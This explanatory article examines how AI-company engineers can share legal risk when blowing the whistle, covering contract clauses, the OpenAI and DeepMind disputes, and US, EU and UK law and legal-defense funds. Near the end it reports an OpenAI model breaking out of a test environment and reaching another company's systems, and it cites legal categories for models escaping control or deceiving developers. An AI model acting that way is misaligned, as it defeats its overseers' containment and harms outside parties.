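# Collective legal defense and coordinated disclosure among technical employees

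## What speaking out costs an employee

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by an insider to someone able to act on it. An insider who reports alone usually also pays alone. Collective legal defense and coordinated disclosure are attempts to change that. In collective legal defense, several people, or donors on their behalf, share the cost of lawyers and legal risk. In coordinated disclosure, two or more insiders reveal information together or by a common plan. (Software-security researchers use the same phrase for the timed publication of a vulnerability, which is a different practice.)

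Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds test results suggesting that a model due for release next week gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The engineer's manager has seen the results and is going ahead with the release. Telling anyone else would put the engineer's salary and large holding of shares at risk.

A **whistleblower** is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. US agencies each define the word more narrowly for their own purposes, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two kinds of contract term restrict what employees may say. A **non-disclosure agreement** (NDA) forbids revealing the employer's confidential information. A **non-disparagement clause** forbids criticizing the employer, and a broad one applies even to criticism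 based on public facts (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

**Vested equity** means shares or share rights that an employee has earned. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, staff must stay six months before any stock vests, a departing researcher told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). **Retaliation** means harming someone because they spoke out, for example by dismissing, demoting or suing them.

A **protected disclosure** is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on what the whistleblower said, to whom, and on what belief. The belief need not turn out to be true; in most statutes a reasonable one is enough. The content is harder. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, contrast California's general law, which protects reports of illegal acts, with New York's, which also protects reports of a serious and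 specific risk to public health or safety. Releasing the engineer's model may break no law at all, so the same report could qualify in one state and fail in the other. (A newer California statute covers some catastrophic AI risks.)

### Adding up the costs

Lost income is the most obvious cost. Whistleblowers can recover some of it through a retaliation case, as back pay or by being reinstated, but only afterwards and usually by settling. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles retaliation complaints under more than twenty federal laws. In fiscal year 2023, it found reasonable cause to believe the employer had retaliated in 23 cases, according to the Government Accountability Office, and 868 other complaints ended in settlements.

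Legal fees can start before an employee speaks out, because the employee may need a lawyer to learn what an NDA permits. More fees may follow if the employee files a retaliation complaint or the employer goes to court to enforce the contract. Many state laws let a successful whistleblower recover fees and economic losses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, but that does not help someone who cannot afford to see the case through. A court could also order the whistleblower to pay the company damages for breaking the contract.

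An employee who speaks out can lose equity. Dismissal stops further shares from vesting, and the company may also try to take back vested shares or to stop the employee from selling them.

Blacklisting happens when other employers in the field refuse to hire a whistleblower. One specialist GAO interviewed thought that some people expect some retaliation at their own workplace but fear blacklisting more. A court order can't easily fix blacklisting, because the employers refusing to hire the whistleblower are not the one the whistleblower reported.

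Speaking out can also cause psychological strain. *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare* (2026) cites a comparative study of 27 Dutch whistleblowers, of whom 85% reported severe or very severe symptoms such as anxiety, depression or sleep problems. The sample is tiny, and people whose cases went badly may have been more willing to take part, but it would be odd to leave strain out just because it can't be measured in money.

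The costs that do have a price fit into a rough formula:

*expected cost = chance of being identified × [chance of dismissal × lost income + chance of suit × (fees + damages) + equity at risk + career harm]*

"Equity at risk" and "career harm" here are already weighted by their likelihood. The numbers below are invented, only to illustrate how the terms combine.

| Term | Invented value |
|---|---|
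| Chance of being identified | 60% |
| Chance of dismissal, once identified | 50% |
| Lost income | $400,000 |
| Chance of suit, once identified | 10% |
| Legal fees | $300,000 |
| Damages | $500,000 |
| Equity at risk (an even chance of losing $1.2 million in shares) | $600,000 |
| Career harm (lower pay in later years) | $320,000 |

Dismissal adds $200,000 (half of $400,000) and a lawsuit adds $80,000 (a tenth of $800,000). With equity and career harm included, the total in brackets is $1.2 million, and 60% of that is $720,000.

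Half of the total comes from the shares. The lawsuit accounts for only $48,000 of it, which is the average cost of a 6% chance of an $800,000 bill in this example. Potential whistleblowers worry about being sued more than that average would suggest, because a person with ordinary savings cannot treat such a risk as equivalent to a certain bill for $48,000. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a researcher who is still deciding whether to speak and who fears a ruinous suit even with a case that would eventually win.

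### What a group can change

A group can spread lost income, legal fees and damages among its members. If ten insiders agree to split legal bills and the company sues one of them, each pays $80,000 instead of one person paying $800,000. The average cost per person stays the same, but nobody faces a ruinous bill. This protection fails if the company sues all ten, because each member then has a bill of their own and splitting the total saves them nothing. Money from outside the group does not have this weakness, and it also lowers the average cost. A donor fund that paid all fees and damages would reduce the engineer's expected cost only modestly, to $672,000, because no legal fund replaces lost shares.

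Acting as a group can also make retaliation less likely, which lowers the chances of dismissal and a lawsuit. A company that could carry on after firing one engineer from a team of twenty may have to end the project if it fires twelve. *Examining Whistleblowing Intention* (2022) describes a "power theory" of whistleblowing, in which the threat of retaliation tends to shrink as the whistleblower's power grows, and a group has more power than any of its members. In the example, cutting the chance of dismissal from 50% to 20% saves $72,000. If the company's caution also halved the equity at risk, that would save another $180,000, so a group with some bargaining power would do well to use it to protect the shares first.

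The effect on credibility is mostly outside the formula. It raises the chance that the report achieves something, which matters to the decision to speak out. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that doubt about whether anyone would act weighed on at least 40% of the whistleblowers they studied. Drawing on aviation cases, Wilson and colleagues argue that insiders who do not know of one another each hold a fragment of the story, and that an employer can easily dismiss the fragments one at a time. Their argument rests on a judgment about what would have happened had those people joined up, so it is suggestive at best. Within the formula, matching accounts could lower the chance of suit and the likely damages, because they help each person show a reasonable belief. This works only if the accounts are independent, since five people repeating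 what a sixth told them add very little.

Finally, a group can hide who spoke first, which lowers each person's chance of being identified. The expected cost is proportional to that chance, so lowering it from 60% to 20% reduces the expected cost from $720,000 to $240,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers how inspectors might check that companies comply with a treaty, describes a design in which every employee would visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that a long meeting would not give anyone away. This is hardly practical at a company with 100,000 staff.

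Anonymity also has a legal drawback. OSHA does not accept anonymous retaliation complaints, because its investigators have to examine what the employer did to a particular person. An engineer who stays anonymous and loses the job anyway must therefore come forward to claim a remedy. Beri and Baker also mention the argument that going public may discourage retaliation, because retaliation against a named whistleblower is easier for everyone to see. It is not obvious whether a group is generally better off signing its names or concealing them.

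Joining a group adds a risk, because each new member might accidentally reveal the plan. GAO's interviewees also warned that many employers can monitor staff communications. If each of ten members had an independent 5% chance of exposing the plan (again an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%.

### Who hears the report

A whistleblower can go to people inside the company, the government, outside experts, or the press and public. The same disclosure can be legally protected when made to one of these audiences and a breach of contract when made to another.

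An NDA is seldom a problem for an engineer who reports inside the company, because the employer already owns the information. The choice of recipient still matters. California's statute on frontier AI developers, as published by FindLaw, protects certain safety staff when they report to a person with authority over them, or to another of these staff who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Complaining to a friend on another team may not be protected. Internal reporting gives the company a chance to fix the danger quietly, but the company may also learn exactly who is unhappy. A GAO specialist said that some organizations staff their reporting channels with a known retaliator.

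Government is usually the safest outside audience. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to an attorney or to federal, state or local officials to report a suspected violation of law. Yet one AI employee, in an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, believed that using government channels would have breached the confidentiality agreements with the company. GAO's interviewees said more generally that a sweeping NDA no court would enforce still keeps people quiet, because they don't know it is unenforceable.

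An employee's protection also depends on which agency receives the tip. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer and can penalize companies that obstruct whistleblowers, but it cannot reverse a firing. The Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition, accepts tips but has no statutory power to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. None of these agencies can guarantee secrecy, because a court may order them to reveal a source.

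Outside experts, such as academics and independent auditors, may be best able to judge whether the engineer is right, but the law mostly treats them as members of the public. Staff might hold back even from reviewers the company has hired. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists fear of breaching a confidentiality agreement among the possible reasons, and recommends that managers tell employees exactly what those agreements cover.

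The press and public can put the most pressure on a company, but a whistleblower who goes to them has the least protection. The trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists. Wilson and colleagues point out that a finding of substantial risk is not necessarily a trade secret, even when the method behind it is. Some warnings can therefore fall outside trade-secret law, though an NDA may still cover them.

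Few whistleblowers report to only one audience. In Beri and Baker's thirty cases, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organization, while at least 83% of the last ones went outside. The sample comes from lists of famous whistleblowers, which surely favors people whose cases became public, but Beri and Baker cite other research that shows the same shift. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises staff at AI companies, urges people to get legal advice before they raise any concern, even internally, because the early steps determine which protections are available later.

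Acting as a group adds a complication, because people who sign the same report can have quite different legal positions. They may have spoken to different people in a different order, and some may not be employees. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's whistleblower provisions leave out contractors and outside evaluators.

### Why technical staff are unusual

Everything so far would apply to a nurse or an accountant. Engineers and researchers differ in three of the formula's terms.

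Technical employees who speak out are easier to identify than many other whistleblowers. Hundreds of people may see a hospital's billing fraud, but perhaps six have read a particular safety evaluation. If a newspaper reports its contents, the company starts with those six suspects, and access logs or a turn of phrase may reveal the source. Removing a name from a document therefore offers little protection, and it helps more to widen the group of people who could have written it.

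Sayidali and colleagues write that equity is a substantial part of compensation at many leading AI companies and is hard to sell, so employees often depend on sales that the company organizes. The employer therefore keeps some control over wealth that staff have already earned, even after they leave. Equity also makes it harder for a group of insiders to recruit colleagues, because all of them would be poorer if the warning succeeded. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites evidence that groups behave dishonestly when they share a reward, and suggests that a product launch or a rising company valuation could be such a reward.

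Because technical employees' skills are scarce, an employer has reason to hesitate before firing one, and an employee who is fired may quickly find work elsewhere. But Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, with lucrative careers to lose. If the few companies that can use a rare skill all see the person who has it as a risk, the skill is worth much less. The harm can also reach the employee's family. LawAI notes that in the San Francisco Bay Area both spouses often work in AI, and California's protections do not extend to family members.

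## The contracts that bind AI staff and the disclosures the law protects

Staff at AI companies often sign agreements that limit what they can say, first when they join and again when they leave. New employees sign an NDA, and sometimes a non-disparagement clause, before they know of anything they might want to disclose. Departing employees may receive a second agreement with wider terms. LawAI points out in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that very few people seriously consider turning down a job over the agreements they sign on joining. The exit agreement can be even harder to refuse, because by then the company may control shares that the employee has earned.

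### How the clauses work

An NDA restricts sharing confidential information, while a non-disparagement clause restricts criticism. If the engineer with the bioweapon test results shows them to a reporter, that breaches the NDA even if the engineer doesn't criticize the company. Suppose instead that the engineer left a year ago, reads about the same model in a newspaper and posts that the company has been reckless. The post doesn't breach the NDA because it reveals nothing confidential, but a broad non-disparagement clause would forbid it. Although truth is a defense to a libel claim, it is generally no defense to a claim that someone broke a promise not to criticize.

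US courts presume freedom of contract, which lets competent adults give up most rights. They sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but employees can't predict when they will. LawAI adds that a company with no wish to silence anyone may still adopt a sweeping NDA as a precaution. An employee therefore can't tell from reading the NDA whether the company wants to silence people.

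Some agreements also forbid signers from revealing that the agreement exists. This adds only a minor burden for one person, but it may be the worst term for a group, because people who cannot mention an agreement cannot find out who else has signed it, compare terms or share a lawyer.

A company that can cancel vested equity can use that power to pressure departing employees into signing an exit agreement. Most employees who decline such an agreement lose only the severance pay on offer. If the company also cancels the shares of everyone who declines, employees must give up pay they have already earned to keep the right to speak. In the invented example, the engineer's shares made up $360,000 of the expected cost, because the company first had to identify the engineer and then had only an even chance of taking the shares. An engineer who refuses to sign an exit agreement is identified at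 once, so if cancellation is then certain, the cost is the shares' full value of $1.2 million.

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Employees usually agree to it when they join, before any dispute arises, so lawyers call it pre-dispute arbitration. The hearing is private, so a retaliation case may leave no public record for the next employee to find. Many clauses also require each employee to bring a claim alone, and the US Supreme Court upheld this kind of term in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). If a company fired ten researchers for signing the same letter, they might need ten separate arbitrations.

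### OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on governance and safety teams at OpenAI. In April 2024 he announced his resignation on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, without mentioning that he had refused to sign an exit agreement. He confirmed the refusal in a comment on 11 May, adding that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

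The comment spread widely. On 17 May, *Vox* published an investigation of the agreements by the journalist Kelsey Piper. The agreements permanently barred former staff from criticizing OpenAI, from doing anything that might damage its finances or reputation, and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the terms risked losing their vested equity. The practice appears to go back to 2017.

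Piper later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. Altman apologized and said he had not known about the cancellation terms, but *Vox* then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them. In a memo to current and former staff, OpenAI confirmed that it had not canceled vested units and would not, whether or not the person had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and to release former staff from the old ones, except where the obligation was mutual.

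Press attention clearly moved the company, since the terms had stood for years and it dropped them within days of the article. It is less certain that Kokotajlo's comment led to the article, because Piper has not confirmed it. Kokotajlo could speak about the agreement only because he had not signed it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz observed that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and so could not talk about it. OpenAI's secrecy therefore depended on every departing employee accepting the terms.

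Kokotajlo's family kept the shares, but when he refused to sign he had every reason to expect that they would lose them. A group could have shared that risk. More than 500 people may have signed such agreements, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites. If 500 people had agreed in advance to replace one refuser's $2 million should the company cancel it, each would have risked $4,000. But the agreements forbade signers to mention them, so they could hardly have arranged this.

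Even after OpenAI's retreat, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. AIWI counts only five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, though others may have been released without saying so. The company later published a policy that prohibits retaliation and affirms the right to report to government agencies, but AIWI doubts that the anti-retaliation promise is legally binding. Bullock and Arnold (2025) object more broadly in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that US law did not change, so any AI company could still propose similar terms.

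Other companies responded to the publicity. In July 2024, after people began asking about similar terms in Anthropic's severance agreements, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing these terms since 1 June and would not enforce them in old agreements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, now grades companies on such terms in an index. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for declaring that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero. The scores measure what companies have published, which may differ from what is in their employees' contracts.

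### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause, 2026

Ten months later, Google faced a dispute over its own contracts. It began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined Google DeepMind, the company's London-based AI lab, in May 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently. Liguori came to object to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes a year of internal protest: a letter to her team, a request to discuss the contract, which a senior manager turned down, and a petition against a Pentagon deal, signed by Liguori and more than 600 colleagues. Google signed the deal anyway in April 2026. Liguori stopped work, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned on 20 October.

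In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) contrasts Liguori with the researchers who had quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Because Liguori objected to current contracts, most of them already public, the NDA was a smaller obstacle than the non-disparagement clause, which forbade criticism of Google for life. She decided to ignore the clause. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". She also made some factual claims, saying in an interview for Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google's complicity* (2026) that Google's own people and an outside consultancy had warned the company, before it signed, that Nimbus could facilitate human rights violations.

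Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Another researcher had also resigned in October over military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). On 3 November *The Washington Post* reported a staff protest, after examining one contract and interviewing two employees. Dozens of people had joined an internal discussion group about the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. Many had signed it as a condition of employment, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which retells the *Post*'s report. One employee argued that if the clause was unenforceable, its only purpose could be to intimidate people.

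A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticize it. A spokesperson told the *Post* that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires, removing the section that extended the ban beyond employment. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google did not amend existing staff's contracts, and that staff kept asking it to.

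So a researcher who joined in 2023 still has a written lifetime ban, plus an executive's assurance that Google will ignore part of it. The assurance covers only criticism after leaving, so it doesn't help someone who wants to speak while still working there. New hires get a contract without the lifetime term, but the ban apparently still applies during their employment. It is also unclear how firm the assurance is. According to Breese, Google "will not" enforce the clause, but The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports only that Google doesn't plan to. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to use a contractual right if someone has relied on that promise. But the company can often withdraw the promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, so an amended contract would be much safer.

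Breese credits Liguori with helping to force the change. The timing supports this for the assurance to existing staff, which came about two weeks after she resigned and in the same week as the *Post*'s report. Her influence on the new-hire contracts is harder to establish, because Google said only that it had changed them "recently". As at OpenAI, one person took the legal risk before anybody knew how the company would react, and the colleagues who protested afterwards faced less risk. Neither company tested its clause in court.

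### Reports inside the company and to government

A company's promise not to enforce a clause is voluntary, but a statute can protect employees without the company's consent. US statutes mostly protect only reports to managers or the government.

For staff in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, the main protection is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken a federal, state or local law or regulation, and who report this to a government agency or to someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. It also forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent such reports. It does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law, or who report lawbreaking to a newspaper.

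California partly filled the first of these gaps with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It lets certain employees report a "catastrophic risk" even if the company has broken no law. The danger must be specific and substantial, with a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. These employees may also report violations of SB 53 itself.

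The engineer with the bioweapon results would probably qualify, because the statute covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A colleague who maintains the company's servers and comes across the same results would not. That colleague might still have a claim under section 1102.5 if the release broke a law. SB 53 makes such a claim more likely, because it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the company ignored its framework or misled the public about the test, any employee in California could report a violation of state law.

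SB 53 also names who may receive the protected report. Outside the company, the recipients are the state Attorney General and federal authorities. The statute bars contracts that prevent disclosures to the listed recipients, who do not include journalists. Two whistleblower lawyers, writing in Bloomberg Government, interpret it as also barring contracts that would stop employees from speaking publicly, but the text does not seem to go that far.

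A frontier developer must itself report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office. An employee who knows that the company missed its deadline can report a clear legal violation, which is much easier to establish than a "specific and substantial" danger. The company's reporting duty does not cover a danger that has yet to cause an incident, as in the engineer's case.

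*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The draft that LawAI analyzed would have covered employees and contractors at frontier companies generally, so the restriction to safety staff is a serious loss. But the legislature also widened the protection by lowering the draft's threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

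The statute's remedies are also weak. Successful whistleblowers can recover lawyers' fees, but unlike other California whistleblower laws, the statute does not expressly provide compensation for economic harm or emotional distress. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which may help an employee more than a lawsuit. The future of state AI laws is also uncertain because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to block them.

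An employee whom the law protects from being fired may still face a claim for revealing a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act grants immunity only if the disclosure is made "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it does not protect an engineer who thinks a release is dangerous but legal. The immunity applies to liability under trade-secret law and does not expressly address claims for breach of contract. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that omits it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the Act.

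### Reports to the press and the public

European law goes further by protecting some disclosures to the public. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They may use the company's internal channel or go straight to a competent authority.

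The law protects whistleblowers who go public if they have already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. They can skip that step if they have reason to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or that the authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach or might expose them to retaliation. An engineer whose company plans to release a model next week might meet the first exception, but a court would decide that only after the engineer had gone public.

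No agreement, including a pre-dispute arbitration agreement, can waive the rights the directive grants. People who make a protected report are not liable for breaking a confidentiality term if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach they reported. The directive also protects contractors, former staff, job applicants, people who help a whistleblower, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. California's statute does not cover most of these people.

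It still covers only breaches, but these include conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without strictly violating them. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so an employee in Paris or Dublin who sees the company ignore a serious risk can report a breach. An employee in San Francisco could send the same report to Brussels, but would struggle to use European employment law to get back a job in California.

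Liguori worked in London, where British law applies. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a contract term insofar as it purports to stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A disclosure can qualify if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. One of these is danger to the health or safety of any individual, and the worker does not need to show that anyone broke the law. On this point, a British AI researcher has better protection than most of their American colleagues.

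Protection still depends on who receives the disclosure. Disclosure to the employer or a lawyer is the easiest to protect, followed by disclosure to an official body that the government has designated for the subject. Workers who go to the press or a private group must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in the circumstances by going outside. Normally, they must also have already raised the matter or have good reason to fear retaliation or the concealment of evidence. A separate rule relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures.

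The Act protects disclosures of information, so it probably leaves much of what Liguori said unprotected. Her account of the warnings about Nimbus might qualify, but her opinion that no good technology can come from inside such companies almost certainly would not. A lifetime non-disparagement clause covers that sort of statement, so the DeepMind staff had good reason to ask for amended contracts even though British law already voids contract terms that prevent whistleblowing.

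The UK government plans to restrict NDAs further. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that victims of crime or workplace harassment would be free to speak to anyone, even if they had signed an NDA. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a critical memoir about the company, argued in a lecture that month that the change should apply to old agreements and that AI insiders need protection too, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). As Burnham described it, the proposal would not help an AI researcher whose complaint concerns neither a crime nor harassment.

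### The federal bills

The US has no federal whistleblower statute written for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues, and a companion bill followed in the House. The act would protect reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of lawbreaking and of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model.

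The bill deals with most of the contract terms AI companies have used. In the text Bullock and Arnold quote, its rights and remedies "may not be waived or altered by any contract", policy or condition of employment. That would make an NDA or a non-disparagement clause unenforceable against a protected report. It would also override arbitration agreements, so a fired employee could go to federal court. An employee who won could get the job back, with double back pay, damages and legal fees. The bill does not ban non-disparagement clauses in general, so a former employee who merely criticized the company in public could still breach one.

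In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They praise the amendment for covering contractors as well as employees, although Bloomberg Government's lawyers read the original bill as already doing so. A later bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues credit all three proposals, though the Great American AI Act only "to an extent", with a reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal and external reports, and a bar on pre-dispute arbitration clauses. They consider Grassley's bill the strongest.

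None of the three bills had become law as of August 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Staff deciding now whether to speak cannot rely on any of these protections.

| Law | Covers a danger that breaks no law? | Protects a report to government? | Protects a report to the press or a private group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No | Yes | No |
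| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks only, for certain safety staff | Attorney General and federal authorities | No |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | No | Yes, in confidence | No, except to a lawyer |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | Yes | Under conditions |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes, if it endangers health or safety | Yes, to designated bodies | Under stricter conditions |
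| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes, if substantial and specific | Yes | Probably not |

### Dangers that break no law

The main argument for protecting reports of dangers that break no law is that legislation lags behind technology. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with Napster, the file-sharing service launched in 1999. Courts took years to settle whether services of its kind were legal, and by then successors had adopted slightly different technology that reopened the question. Such delays are more serious for AI, because a dangerous model may cause harm before anyone knows whether releasing it was illegal.

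In a recent example from Sayidali and colleagues, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Expecting the employee to find a statute that the test would violate seems unreasonable, particularly as the people who notice such risks are engineers, not lawyers.

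Lawmakers have also protected such reports before, without obvious disaster. Federal employees have had protection for decades when they report substantial and specific dangers, and railroad workers can report hazardous conditions that violate no rule. Like New York, Illinois protects reports of such dangers, and it does so for employees in every industry, as LawAI points out.

Part of the case against is that the standard is vague. A company can check whether it has broken a rule, but it can't easily check whether one of its researchers might reasonably find a release dangerous. AI researchers disagree sharply about risk, and a broad standard could make it hard to discipline anyone who has ever raised a concern. The words "substantial and specific" partly address this problem. Bullock and Arnold expect them to exclude highly speculative fears about the future, which would disappoint some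 of the people most worried about AI.

The other objection is that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's employee and receive the rival's methods, or even the trained model, as a "safety disclosure". Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. LawAI adds that describing a model's harmful capability in detail may help somebody reproduce it. A newspaper that published the engineer's bioweapon results in full could do more harm than the release.

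This is a strong argument against protecting unlimited publication, but a much weaker one against protecting confidential reports to government, because officials can receive a secret without passing it to a competitor. The proposed federal bill roughly follows this reasoning. It protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only when they go to certain recipients, which do not include private safety groups.

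There are reasons to include those groups. Outside experts may understand a test result better than the officials who receive it, and an agency may be slow to act or have a stake in the outcome. An American engineer with Liguori's objection to the Pentagon contract could report it to the federal government, which is also the customer. A private group could also compare warnings from several companies, which no single employee can do.

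However, a private group can't compel a company to do anything, may have no legal duty to keep the information secret, and is unlikely to be well defended against foreign intelligence services. Legislators would also have to decide which groups qualify, because otherwise any competitor could set one up. LawAI suggests that a formal government channel would ease companies' worries about keeping information secret, especially if it were the only protected channel.

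The British and European conditions are a reasonable compromise. They let a whistleblower go outside official channels when those have failed or would be dangerous, and they still let the company sue someone who publishes secrets for no good reason. Their weakness is that the whistleblower learns only afterwards whether a court thinks the conditions were met. Congress could reduce that uncertainty by approving particular outside bodies in advance and requiring them to meet security standards. Until it does, an American employee who wants a safety group's opinion should first ask a lawyer which facts the contract allows them to share, often at their own expense.

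## Funds that pay for lawyers and lost income

Three nonprofits offer to pay for a whistleblower's lawyer or provide one for free. LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology), which the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, runs the AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund. Psst.org, founded the same year, supports tech workers and can match people who have similar concerns. The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers in many industries since 2017. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* compares the three for AI insiders.

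### What happens to a request

Suppose the engineer with the bioweapon results contacts The Signals Network. The engineer should send the first message from a personal device, describing a short timeline and the kind of help needed, without attaching any documents. At this stage, the engineer can stay anonymous and speak to a lawyer for free.

Getting money involves more steps. The Signals Network's *Whistleblower Protection Fund Application* (2024) asks what the applicant disclosed and how, what retaliation followed, how much money they need and by when, whether they could pay it themselves, and which other funders they have approached. A journalist or lawyer can apply on the whistleblower's behalf. According to The Signals Network's *Whistleblower Protection Fund*, a team under the legal director assesses the application and decides whether to send it to three members of the organization's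 two boards, who then decide at their discretion. Successful applicants sign a form setting out the grant's conditions. AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)* puts the processing time at one or two days, though The Signals Network warns only that it will take time.

The fund is for people who have disclosed, or are disclosing, wrongdoing to the media or an official body. An engineer who has complained only to a manager doesn't qualify yet, but can still get advice, which is open to people considering disclosure. The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers* warns that nobody "can reasonably rely on the availability of any support services in advance", so the engineer has to decide whether to disclose before knowing whether anyone will pay.

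This is a serious weakness, because fear of the bill deters people before they disclose anything. But funds have reasons not to promise more. A binding promise to pay if something bad happens looks a lot like insurance, which US states regulate. A fund that promised to cover the cost of breaking an NDA might also face a claim that it had induced the breach.

LASST has narrower terms. It pays only for US legal matters, according to AIWI's *LASST*. It can cover advice before a disclosure, defense against retaliation, help with subpoenas, and technical experts who assist the lawyers. Whistleblowers don't have to prove financial need. Journalists and relatives who helped them can also apply, but LASST considers their finances. The fund prefers to pay once an expense has arisen, but can pay in advance if necessary. It is unclear whether the fund still operates. AIWI lists it, but Civic Tech Field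 Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, marks it as inactive.

Psst.org covers legal and living costs and names no excluded expenses, according to AIWI's *Psst.org*, but it decides each case separately.

| | LASST | Psst.org | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | US legal matters | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Outside lawyers | Yes | Limited | Yes |
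| Living costs | No | During proceedings | Yes, but not long-term |
| Security and mental health | No | Yes | Yes |
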